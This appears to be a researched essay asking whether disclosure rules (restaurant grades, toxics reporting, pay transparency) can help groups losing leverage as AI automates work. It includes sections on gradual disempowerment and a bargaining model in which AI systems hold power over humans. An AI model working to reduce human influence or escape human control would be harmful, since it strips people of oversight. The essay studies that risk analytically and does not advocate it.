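# Whether transparency can help groups that are losing economic and political leverage

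## What does it mean for a group to lose leverage?

Transparency policies require or encourage organizations to publish facts about their own conduct, such as a factory's emissions, a hospital's death rates or the pay of a company's managers. The people who adopt these policies expect readers to respond to the facts, and they expect managers or officials to behave better in anticipation. The effect of a policy therefore depends largely on what its readers can do. Leverage is a group's ability to penalize a decision-maker or to withhold something the decision-maker needs. Several economists and AI researchers argued in the 2020s that artificial intelligence (AI) could take much of this ability away from ordinary people, first as workers and then as customers, taxpayers and citizens.

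Leverage comes from several sources. The most familiar is labor, since warehouse packers who strike in December can stop parcels from going out. Customers have leverage over a supermarket because they can shop elsewhere, and investors have leverage over a company because they can sell their shares, as when a pension fund sells its stake in a mining company. Residents have leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, since a town that drives away its shopkeepers loses the tax they paid. Residents can also vote out a mayor who closed the swimming pool. Even people whose work and money nobody wants can gain leverage through disruption. For example, farmers who block a motorway with their tractors can probably get a meeting with a minister.

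Most people spend, save and pay taxes out of their wages, so a group whose labor loses value tends to lose influence as customers, investors and taxpayers some time later. Its ability to vote and to cause disruption does not depend on wages, and much of the disagreement about AI and power is about whether these two sources of leverage would remain effective without the others.

How much a group can obtain depends on how well the other side could manage without it. Mohseni (2026) models this as bargaining in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Two parties divide one unit of resources. If they agree, the weaker party gets a share x, and the stronger party keeps 1 − x and uses it at full productivity. If they fail to agree, the stronger party keeps everything but works at only a fraction θ of full productivity, because it lacks what the weaker party supplies. The stronger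 party gains from agreement only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the weaker party can never get more than 1 − θ. An employer who could do 90 percent as well with no staff has no commercial reason to give the staff more than a tenth. If the weaker party could also reduce the stronger party's output by a fraction γ of its potential when talks break down, the ceiling rises to 1 − θ + γ. Because γ is a fraction of potential output, a strike or blockade that does a fixed amount of damage raises the ceiling less as the stronger party's potential output grows.

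In Mohseni's model, the stronger party is a population of AI systems. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the stronger party is instead the people who control it, and this is the case that matters for most of today's companies and governments. AI capability affects the ceiling only indirectly. Greater capability hurts the weaker party by raising θ or lowering γ, and Mohseni assumes it will do both but does not derive either effect from the model. The assumption is plausible, though it could fail if the economy kept producing new tasks that only humans can do.

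### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed it as an alternative to scenarios in which an AI system suddenly seizes power. In this account, people can lose influence without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry may have a good reason of its own to replace people with AI, usually that its competitors are doing so.

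Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that large institutions serve human wants tolerably well, and they give two explanations. One is explicit action, as when people vote, buy, boycott, strike and choose their employers. The other is implicit, and they think it matters more. Institutions need people in order to function, so those in charge must keep people fed, educated, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. US consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and payments for labor are about 60 percent, so the American economy is mostly people making things for other people. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money to spend mainly because he or she also does useful work.

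AI would weaken both mechanisms at once. A union's threat to strike is weaker when the employer can replace its members with AI systems. An industry that people refuse to work in on principle could use AI instead. Households whose wages fall have less to spend, so firms have less reason to cater to them. For government, the same paper cites taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits depends less on a skilled and productive population. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government must take care not to antagonize them or their families. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that restraint and make revolt harder.

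Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would not solve the problem by taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the proceeds, because citizens who live on these payments would have lost their economic leverage over the state and would depend on it for income.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, perhaps richer than now, through share ownership or public payments, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI-driven businesses outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni's model shows roughly how the first could turn into something worse. If AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, humans need only a share of 1/s to live as well as they did before AI. If s is 10, their share can fall to a tenth of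 all resources, and they lose influence without becoming poorer. But if the other side could do 95 percent as well without them, and they have no way to harm it, they can bargain for at most a twentieth, which is half of what they need to live as well as before.

Not everyone accepts that people would lose political rights as they became less important to the economy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the objection that its own proposals would hasten disempowerment. It argues that politics will protect people from dangers that are not economic, because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not dispute that elections could continue, but they expect elections to matter less as politicians rely on AI systems for advice and drafting, and as the state needs less cooperation from the public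 between elections. The disagreement is over whether a vote gives people leverage by itself or only because the state needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If a vote gives leverage by itself, people could lose most of their economic leverage and still correct their governments.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the labor-market part of this argument three years earlier in *The Turing Trap* (2022), which distinguishes AI that augments people from AI that automates what they already do. A bulldozer augments its driver, and a builder will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. In such cases the machine complements the worker, who is still needed for production and can insist on a share of the gains. A machine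 that copies what a worker does is a substitute, and the worker's bargaining power falls as the machine gets cheaper.

Brynjolfsson extends the point from wages to politics. Economic theory holds that whoever controls an asset a business cannot do without gets both a higher income and a say in decisions. For most of history that asset was know-how, which employers could not own because it was in people's heads. No one person could know enough to run an industry, so the power that came with knowledge stayed dispersed. Once software holds the same knowledge, a company can own it, transfer it and gather it in one place. Concentrated wealth then tends to bring concentrated political power. The trap in the title is that people without power have no way to improve their position.

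He too considers redistribution, and grants that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But the recipients would "depend precariously on the decisions of those in control of the technology", since they could do little to stop a later change that left them with nothing. He cites free trade as a precedent, where economists recommended opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and abandoned the compensation.

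Brynjolfsson is more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues because he thinks societies can choose whether to build AI that augments workers or AI that replaces them. For most of the past two centuries, augmentation has mattered more than automation, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. He blames the current shift towards automation partly on policy, such as a US tax code that in 2021 taxed top labor incomes at 37 percent and long-term capital gains at 20 percent. He also warns that newer technologies may not follow the historical pattern. This seems right, because no earlier machine could take over such a wide range of mental work.

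### How much leverage have workers lost so far?

Labor's share, the part of output or income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is the usual measure of their bargaining position. In the United States, it was 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, and interprets the recent fall as a marked worsening of labor's bargaining position. By a broader measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half, Justin Lahart reports in Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and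 Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*.

These numbers appear to conflict with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that labor's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. They used a different data series, and the level varies considerably with the definition. But the official American series shows a long decline, and most of it happened before AI could have been responsible. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the sustained fall from the early 2000s and finds that the drop since the pandemic resembles what happened after earlier recessions. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the productivity gains behind the record largely predate the AI boom, though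 he sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50 percent. Other possible causes include imports, the growth of a few very profitable firms and the decline of unions.

Part of the fall may also come from how income is counted. Owners of law firms and medical practices increasingly take their income as profit rather than wages for tax reasons. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by econjared, reports that the economists Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this relabeling. The official calculation also counts customs duties and similar taxes as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them, and US customs duties have surged. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) excludes those taxes and finds that labor's share fell from about 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, then did not fall between the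 release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026.

Prakken looked for evidence that AI is lowering labor's share of income and could not yet find it. His result carries some weight because he expects AI to lower that share eventually. In the standard textbook case, when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use 1 percent more of it per worker, so the split of income stays the same. But AI agents are close substitutes for some workers, so as AI prices fall, firms should increase their use of AI more than proportionately, and capital's share should grow.

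Employment records show more precisely who is affected. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payrolls of a fixed set of US firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people full-time. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, as the argument of *The Turing Trap* would predict, and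 experienced workers show no comparable gap.

It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. Controlling for education shrinks it, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect than these payroll data do. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed little. This matters for leverage because workers with jobs can still threaten to stop work, while graduates who haven't been hired have no labor to withhold.

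There is less to report about the other sources of leverage, but votes clearly still matter. Lahart notes that anger over living costs helped the Democrats make large gains in the 2026 midterm elections, and Jason Draho, an asset manager at UBS, told him that he expects politics to limit how far labor's share can fall. So the broad loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe remains a forecast. American workers have been losing ground for 25 years, mostly for reasons that predate AI, and AI may now be adding to the losses of early-career workers.

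That leaves some time to prepare, and one proposal is to make AI delegation public. AI delegation means giving an AI system work or decisions that people used to handle. A company might have to publish how many jobs it has automated or which decisions it leaves to software. Workers, customers and voters who still have leverage could act on this information. Can publishing it also help people who are losing the means to respond?

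## How does disclosure change what an organization does?

Whether publicity can help people who are losing leverage depends on how it changes conduct. The fullest account is *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Fung, Graham and Weil compared eighteen schemes, fifteen of them American, that require organizations to publish specific facts about their products or practices. According to Paul Starr's review in The American Prospect, they counted 133 such schemes adopted by the US federal government alone between 1996 and 2005. The three began as skeptics and partly changed their minds, because some schemes clearly worked while others were expensive failures.

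### The disclosure cycle

Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as a cycle between a discloser, the organization that has to publish, and an audience of customers, workers, investors, voters or officials who might act on the facts. After the discloser publishes, members of the audience notice the facts and understand what they mean for a choice they have to make. Some then choose differently, for example by shopping elsewhere. The discloser notices the change, works out the reason for it and changes its own practice. If any of these steps fails, the practice usually continues.

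Disclosure can change what both consumers and organizations do and still not achieve its purpose. For example, shoppers who read nutrition labels might switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, and bakers might respond by making more of them. The labels would then have failed to reduce heart disease.

People tend to use information that is worth the trouble of getting, reaches them when and where they decide, and makes sense to them. The main obstacle for a group with little leverage is that information has little value to people who have no choice. A hygiene grade is not much use in a town with one restaurant, although a bad grade might persuade some people to eat at home. Since 1983, US rules have required employers to give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals. In one study, workers understood only about 60 percent of the sheets. But even workers who understand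 everything may find it hard to change jobs or to persuade a manager to buy a different solvent.

Managers respond when the audience's reaction affects something they care about, such as profit, market share or public support. They also have to interpret the reaction correctly. A cereal company losing sales of a sugary brand might blame a competitor's advertising when the real cause is the nutrition label. Some managers can't respond quickly even if they want to. A car maker, for example, may need three or four years to redesign a model that rolls over too easily.

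Leverage matters most at this last step. Fung and colleagues give the example of people who move away from a polluting factory. They have understood the figures and acted on them at considerable expense, but the factory has lost nothing and so has no reason to change.

The last step can also come early, because managers who expect customers or investors to react may improve a product before anyone complains. This makes it hard to study sanctions, which here means any costs that an audience imposes in response to what it learns, such as lost sales, strikes or fines. A scheme may work so well that nobody has to impose one.

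### A scheme that worked and one that failed

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later, the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display their inspection results in the window as a grade of A, B or C. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but now diners could see the results at the door.

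Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied the effects using inspection records and confidential sales-tax data for more than 13,000 restaurants. Before the county introduced grade cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 during the three years they studied, but they credit the cards with an increase of roughly 5 percent.

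They also reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. This finding helped make restaurant grades the standard example of successful disclosure, and Fung and colleagues relied on it when they classed the scheme as highly effective. Later research has cast doubt on it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. They applied the original method to neighboring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent benefit.

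In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledge that the decline is pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison seems more informative, because the outbreak affected those counties too.

This dispute also weakens the evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, and Jin and Leslie used the hospital data to argue against this. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, reports some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that diners shifted their spending to restaurants with better grades.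 How much the restaurants improved in response is less certain.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, supports the idea that restaurants respond. The researchers worked with the city and the review website Yelp to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12 percent at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. The researchers then added a prominent warning for restaurants below the same cutoff, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9 percent. The warning contained little new information, which suggests that many people had overlooked the score. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another one.

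Layoff notices are the clearest failure described in *Full Disclosure*. A 1988 federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, requires large employers to give workers and local officials 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. These WARN notices have advantages over most disclosures because they are easy to understand, workers care intensely about the contents, and managers can hardly miss the reaction. But Fung and colleagues found few documented cases in which an employer changed its decision after giving notice, and the notices did little to help workers find new jobs. Employers can also avoid giving notice by spreading a layoff over time, so that fewer than 50 people lose their jobs at once.

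Fung and colleagues mainly blame the timing. Employers make these decisions long before the 60 days begin, which leaves unions and towns little time to organize a response, and people who are still working full-time can't easily search for another job. Workers' lack of leverage may also be a reason. A restaurant needs diners next week, but a company that is closing a plant has already decided it can do without the people who work there, so it has little to fear if they threaten to stop working. A year's notice would solve the problem if timing were the only cause, but if workers also lack leverage, longer notice would help mainly when the employer still needs the plant to run during that year.

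### Exit, voice and the power to enforce

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organization that treats them badly. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes banks or a nurse resigns. Voice means trying to change the organization from within, for example through a complaint, a union grievance or a question at a shareholders' meeting. Exit hurts the organization even if those who leave don't explain why, but voice works only if managers have a reason to listen, which is often the possibility that people will leave. Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organization then stops hearing their complaints.

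Few workers who handle dangerous chemicals can easily find another job, and few can change how their workplace operates. Every documented case in which training and hazard information made a difference came from a workplace with a union, according to Fung and colleagues, and more than 90 percent of private workplaces had no union.

Voice can succeed even for people with almost no power of exit, as mortgage disclosure in the US shows. Banks there must publish figures on their home loans by race, gender and income. Applicants rarely look at these figures, and a bank that has turned someone down does not fear losing that person's business. But community groups used the figures to make public cases against particular banks, and federal regulators considered them when a bank applied to merge with another. Banks tended to improve their lending before applying, and lending to Black and other minority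 borrowers increased during the 1990s. The complaints mattered because regulators could refuse mergers that the banks wanted.

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, Jonathan Fox (2007), who studies accountability at American University, distinguishes soft accountability, in which an institution has to answer for its conduct, from hard accountability, in which it also faces consequences. Separately, he calls transparency clear if it reveals how an institution actually behaves and opaque if it does not, as when a ministry publishes its total spending on roads but not which contractors it paid. A WARN notice is quite clear, but it doesn't require the employer to justify the layoff or face consequences for it. Mortgage data led to hard accountability, at least for banks that wanted to merge.

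Fox later criticized research that tests information by itself. In *Social Accountability*, Fox (2015) argues that many field experiments rest on optimistic assumptions about the power of information to make people act together and influence the state. He finds it more promising to make collective action easier and also strengthen the government's capacity to respond. "Voice needs teeth to have bite," he writes, and adds that teeth may not bite without voice. For example, a labor inspectorate may have all the legal powers it needs but not use them until someone complains.

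A regulator's power to punish depends on the law and on officials' willingness to enforce it, not directly on whether the person complaining is a valuable worker or customer. Information backed by enforcement could therefore keep helping people who have lost their economic leverage, as long as they have enough political influence to preserve the law. Whether a vote alone gives them that influence is disputed.

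### A simple model of customer pressure

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much effect publicity can have when a group spends less at a business and so has less spending to take elsewhere. It covers only the effect of customers leaving.

Suppose that a company makes an extra $2 million a year from a practice that one group of its customers dislikes, and that it has to disclose this practice. Its expected loss from their reaction is:

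expected loss = R × m × s × n × a

R is the company's annual revenue and m is the profit it loses for each dollar of lost sales. The group accounts for a share s of sales, a share n of the group notices the disclosure, and a share a of those who notice buy elsewhere. In this example, R is $100 million, m is 0.4 and a is 0.2. If half of the group notices, one in ten of its members leaves. The Yelp study found a similar fall of 12 percent in purchase intentions, though intentions on a website are not the same as sales.

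| Group's share of sales (s) | Share of group that notices (n) | Expected loss | Is the $2 million practice still profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | $3.2 million | No |
| 50% | 50% | $2.0 million | Breaks even |
| 20% | 50% | $0.8 million | Yes |
| 25% | 100% | $2.0 million | Breaks even |
| 20% | 100% | $1.6 million | Yes |

When the group buys 80 percent of what the company sells, the company expects to lose $3.2 million, so a manager who cares only about profit would end the practice. When the group's share is 20 percent, the expected loss is only $0.8 million and the manager would continue. Even if a better publicity campaign made everyone in the group notice, the loss would rise only to $1.6 million, still less than the practice earns.

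If half of the group notices the practice, the company breaks even on it when the group accounts for 50 percent of sales. If everyone notices, that share falls to 25 percent. Informing every member instead of half would therefore make the practice unprofitable if the group accounts for between 25 and 50 percent of sales. A smaller group could succeed only if more of its members were willing to leave. At 20 percent of sales, a quarter of them would have to leave, even if everyone noticed. Below 5 percent, the group could not make the practice unprofitable even if every member noticed and left, because the company would lose less than $2 million.

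Publicity mainly raises n. It may also raise a, for instance by helping people coordinate a boycott, but it doesn't restore the group's share of sales, s. Because the terms multiply, a small s limits the effect of raising the others.

Other audiences can add to the company's loss. Suppose the remaining customers, who account for 80 percent of sales, care less about the practice, so that half of them notice and a tenth of those leave. The company would lose another $1.6 million. If the affected group has a 20 percent share and only half of it notices, the total loss would be $2.4 million, enough to make the practice unprofitable. A 10 percent chance of a $15 million fine would have a similar effect, adding $1.5 million to the expected loss. The small group would then get what it wants mostly because of what other people do.

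The model does not account for customers who leave in anger and come back a month later, so the company may lose less than the formula implies. It also leaves out cautious managers, who may overestimate the danger and give in to a threat that would have done little harm. Finally, the model may be wrong to assume that managers change a practice only when they expect to lose money by keeping it.

### Can disclosure work without sanctions?

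A group's loss of leverage would matter less if organizations often improved simply because they had to disclose what they do. The usual example of such improvement is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after the chemical leak at Bhopal, India. It requires factories to report each year how many pounds of listed toxic chemicals they release. As soon as the requirement took effect, executives of several major companies announced plans to cut their toxic pollution by as much as 90 percent. Reported releases fell substantially over the next decade, according to Fung and colleagues.

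The fall in releases is puzzling because so few people punished the polluters. Home buyers, renters, job seekers and shoppers seldom considered the figures, and most environmental groups did not make them central to their campaigns. One study found a very small effect on house prices, although other research found some effect on expensive homes and on those very close to a factory.

Part of the answer is that releases fell less than the reports suggested. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes the inventory as a compromise with manufacturers and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency, both of which had opposed it. The law covered a limited number of chemicals and companies, and it let companies estimate their releases and change their methods without notice. It also counted pounds regardless of toxicity, so a factory could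 improve its figures by replacing a chemical with a smaller amount of a more poisonous one.

Researchers later found inaccuracies in the reports on lead and nitric acid, and some of the reported decreases reflected only changes in how companies reported. Trends also differed widely between states, industries and years. The true reduction in pollution is uncertain, and the reduction in harm to health is even more uncertain. But some companies did take steps to prevent pollution, and these efforts need an explanation.

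Companies may have cut pollution because managers discovered waste. The law made chief executives sign their companies' reports, and some said this forced them to pay attention to total toxic pollution for the first time. Companies had paid for the solvents that escaped through their chimneys, so some reductions probably saved money. If discovery were the whole explanation, a confidential report to the chief executive would have worked as well as a published one.

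Another explanation is that executives felt ashamed to see their companies on newspaper lists of the worst polluters. Companies with national reputations to protect were especially likely to make long-term commitments. This could reflect shame, but it could also reflect commercial interest, since a good reputation helps a company sell its products and recruit staff. At first, share prices fell when companies revealed unexpectedly large releases, but investors' reaction was short-lived.

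Fear of regulation is a better-supported explanation. Some members of Congress and federal regulators had wanted stricter controls on toxic chemicals for more than a decade but lacked reliable data. Once the inventory provided it, they responded with stricter laws and rules, and enforcement officials used the figures to guide their work. A company that expected new limits had good reason to cut its releases early. This would explain why firms acted so quickly and why local residents' indifference mattered so little. The inventory is therefore weak evidence that disclosure works without sanctions, because the companies probably expected the government to impose them.

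No one can say exactly how much each motive contributed. The largest companies had the most waste to find, but they also had famous names and drew regulators' attention. A better test would compare companies that had to publish their releases with similar companies that had to measure them but report them only to their own executives.

Chemical data sheets raise the same difficulty. In an early survey, 30 percent of employers said they had switched to safer chemicals, although workers made little use of the sheets. Employers may have worried about lawsuits. Companies that bought chemicals also used the sheets when dealing with manufacturers, who have to take such customers seriously.

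The results of heart surgery in New York more seriously challenge the idea that disclosure needs sanctions to work. The state began publishing death rates for heart surgery in 1990. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, death rates fell significantly over the first three years, and by 1992 New York had the lowest rate for bypass surgery of any state. Lost business does not appear to explain the improvement, because patients and managed-care insurers did not seem to use the reports, and hospitals with better results did not gain market share. Surgeons may have been embarrassed by poor results, or hospitals may have learned for the first time that others were doing better.

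The New York evidence has problems of its own. An evaluation of the first ten years found that patient numbers fell at hospitals with relatively high death rates, which suggests that some hospitals did lose business. A hospital can also improve its figures by refusing the sickest patients if the adjustment for illness is imperfect. After Pennsylvania introduced a similar scheme, more than half of the state's cardiac surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill people. But in broader Medicare data from 1994 to 1999, adjusted death rates were lower in regions that published surgical results, so refusing the sickest patients may not explain the whole improvement.

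Disclosure can therefore also work without sanctions, when managers or professionals already want the result but lack information about how they are doing. Surgeons, for example, want their patients to survive, and factory owners want to stop losing expensive chemicals.

Discovery is less useful to people whose interests conflict with the organization's. An employer that counts the jobs it has automated may find that automation saves even more money than it thought, and decide to automate further. Shame might restrain some employers, but it is unreliable because, as Fox points out in a 2007 article, the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure. Executives may also care more about what investors and other executives think of them than about what the people they lay off think. When an organization profits from a practice that harms a group, its managers usually need to expect a penalty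 or lost business before they will give it up, though that pressure can come from regulators or customers outside the group.

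## Do workers gain from information when their bargaining power stays the same?

Employers usually gain by paying less, so pay is a good test of whether information helps people whose interests conflict with an organization's. Secrecy about pay seems to favor the employer. A warehouse worker who doesn't know that a colleague earns $3 an hour more for the same job is unlikely to ask for the same rate. Many governments have therefore passed pay transparency laws, which either make employers reveal what they pay or stop them from punishing workers who discuss it. The effects of these laws have varied widely, depending on whose pay workers learn about and what they can do with the information.

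### Why open pay can lower wages

Most discussion of pay transparency focuses on underpaid workers, who find out what their colleagues earn and ask for more. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad‐Hurson (2023) asked what employers would do if they expected those requests. In their model, an employer bargains separately with each worker. The worker doesn't know how much her work is worth to the employer, and the employer doesn't know what other jobs she could get.

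Suppose ten people do the same job for $20 an hour and each brings in $30, so the employer makes $10 an hour on each. One worker, Ana, asks for $26 and hints that she will leave otherwise. If pay is secret, agreeing costs the employer $6 an hour, and refusing costs it $10 an hour if she leaves. The employer should therefore agree if it thinks she is more than 60 percent likely to leave.

If pay is open, the other nine workers will ask for $26 too. Agreeing to Ana's request would then cost $60 an hour, while refusing still costs at most $10, so the employer should refuse even if Ana is certain to leave. Ana can work this out too, so transparency makes the refusal believable. She then has no reason to keep asking unless she has a better job to go to.

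Some workers still benefit. A worker too timid to bargain, who would have accepted $17 when pay was secret, may get the going rate once she can see it. But the employer expects workers to ask for the going rate and sets it lower, so pay becomes more equal but falls on average.

This can happen only if workers have some individual bargaining power to lose. If an employer already pays everyone the same and refuses every request for more, disclosing the wage changes very little. The model therefore predicts a small effect where individual bargaining power is low.

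*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), an early version of this work, used data from online markets for low-skill temporary jobs, some of which showed pay more openly than others. Wages were more equal but lower where pay was more transparent. Transparency also led employers to hire more people, and it raised their profits by 27 percent in an online field experiment. The extra hiring benefits people who would otherwise have had no work, even if the jobs paid less.

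To test the model on ordinary jobs, Cullen and Pakzad‐Hurson compared wages before and after US state laws took effect that protect the right of private-sector workers to tell coworkers what they earn. Wages fell by about 2 percent. They fell least where workers had little individual bargaining power, because people who never bargained individually had less to lose. Heavily unionized occupations are an example, since a collective contract leaves each member little to negotiate alone. But union members may have a lot of leverage through the union, so this result does not mean that transparency is good for powerless workers.

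These laws didn't make employers publish anything, and many workers probably still kept their pay private. The 2 percent is therefore the effect of making it safer to discuss pay, and full publication might have a larger effect.

### Whose pay changed when gaps closed?

Other laws aim to reduce pay gaps between men and women. Since 2018, more than 10,000 UK firms have had to publish their gender pay gap each year, along with the proportions of men and women at different pay levels. Duchini, Simion and Turrell (2020), in *Pay Transparency and Cracks in the Glass Ceiling*, estimate that the requirement reduced the gap by 15 percent. It lowered men's real hourly pay by 2.8 percent but did not significantly raise women's. Women also became 5 percent more likely to work in occupations with above-median wages, so some may earn more later.

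Denmark has required similar reporting within companies since 2006. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap at the affected companies shrank by about 13 percent, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. In both countries, the gap narrowed mostly because employers held down pay for the higher-earning group. *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025) interprets the wider research on coworkers' pay similarly, as showing that wages within a firm often converge because average earnings fall, and that the lowest-paid workers frequently get no raise.

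These laws had some success in increasing equality, but in the short run they did little to get more money out of employers. A woman whose male colleague gets a smaller raise is no better off financially, though she may well value the fairer treatment.

Sometimes people other than the workers use the information. In 2010, California made its cities post employees' salaries online. In *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?*, Mas (2017) found that in cities disclosing salaries for the first time, top managers' pay fell by about 7 percent relative to cities that had already disclosed them, and managers became much more likely to quit. He attributes the cuts to public dislike of high salaries, so disclosure here strengthened residents against the city's employees.

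### Salary ranges in job advertisements

Knowing what another employer would pay helps workers in a different way, by showing them leverage they already have. A nurse who earns $38 an hour and sees a hospital across town advertising $43 can apply there. She can also ask her own hospital to match the offer, with a realistic threat to leave. The vacancy and her skills already gave her this leverage, but she didn't know she had it until she saw the advertisement.

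Many workers seem to need better information about what they could earn elsewhere. Arnold and colleagues cite research by Jäger and others, which found that workers tend to underestimate this amount because they assume that other employers pay about what they earn now. An employer can take advantage of this by offering only enough to keep them from looking for another job.

In January 2021, Colorado became the first US state to require employers to state expected pay in job advertisements. The effect on wages was hard to predict. Existing staff could see what their employer offered new recruits, so the employer might refuse individual raises more firmly, as in the example of Ana. Employers could also see what their competitors paid and perhaps use this to keep wages down. But workers could compare employers more easily, which might force wages up.

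Arnold and colleagues compared Colorado with states that did not require employers to include pay in job advertisements. The share of Colorado advertisements that included pay rose from about 35 percent to nearly 70 percent. To see whether employers were offering more, the researchers looked only at jobs whose advertisements included pay both before and after the law. Advertised salaries for these jobs rose by 3.6 percent.

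Advertised salaries don't prove that anyone earned more, because an employer could advertise a generous range and then pay at the bottom of it. The same researchers therefore examined earnings that workers reported to the website Glassdoor. These rose by 1.3 percent relative to other states, for existing staff as well as new recruits. Official wage records also showed a 1.3 percent increase across all the US state and local laws that took effect before July 2024. The researchers found no fall in employment or in the number of job advertisements, and no increase in the education or experience that employers asked for.

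Wages rose about as much at companies that had always advertised their pay as at companies that had just begun to disclose it. This is the most informative result, because the law revealed nothing new about the companies that had always advertised, so their own staff should have had no new reason to renegotiate. Competition between employers explains it well, since these companies now had to compete with rivals whose pay applicants could see.

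*Effects of Pay Transparency Laws on the Labor Market* (He and Upmanyu, 2026) extended the analysis to California and Washington, which adopted similar laws in 2023. It compared these two states and Colorado with others where workers also had a protected right to discuss pay, which helps separate the effect of the advertisements from the effect that Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson studied. Real wages rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percent on average, with a larger increase in Colorado (3.2 to 4.4 percent) than in the other two states (0.6 to 1.3 percent). The unusual labor market of the pandemic may explain part of Colorado's increase, so the smaller estimates seem a safer guide to what such laws usually do.

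The gains were uneven. In Colorado, wages rose by about 5 percent for workers with a bachelor's degree and about 2 percent for those without one. Men's wages rose significantly in all three states, but women's did so only in Colorado. Everyone could read the same advertisements, so those who gained more may have had better alternatives or felt more able to ask for higher pay.

Colorado got these results while fining employers very little. By October 2024, its labor department had received 1,747 complaints and collected $238,000 in fines, about $136 per complaint. Some employers tried to avoid the law by excluding Coloradans from remote jobs, until the department clarified that any firm with at least one employee in the state had to include pay in its advertisements for such jobs. In the places that adopted these laws early, about a quarter of the advertisements that should include pay still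 don't, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025).

An advertisement can also comply without helping applicants much, since a range of $50,000 to $150,000 gives them little idea of what to ask for. He and Upmanyu used an index that counts narrow ranges as more informative, and still found that the amount of pay information nearly doubled. But broad ranges may discourage women from applying and affect how they negotiate, according to a Cornell University study described in SHRM's *Wide Salary Ranges May Undermine Pay Transparency Goals*. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, counts 18 states, plus Washington, D.C., that required salary ranges in 2026.

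### Do employers fear what workers will do?

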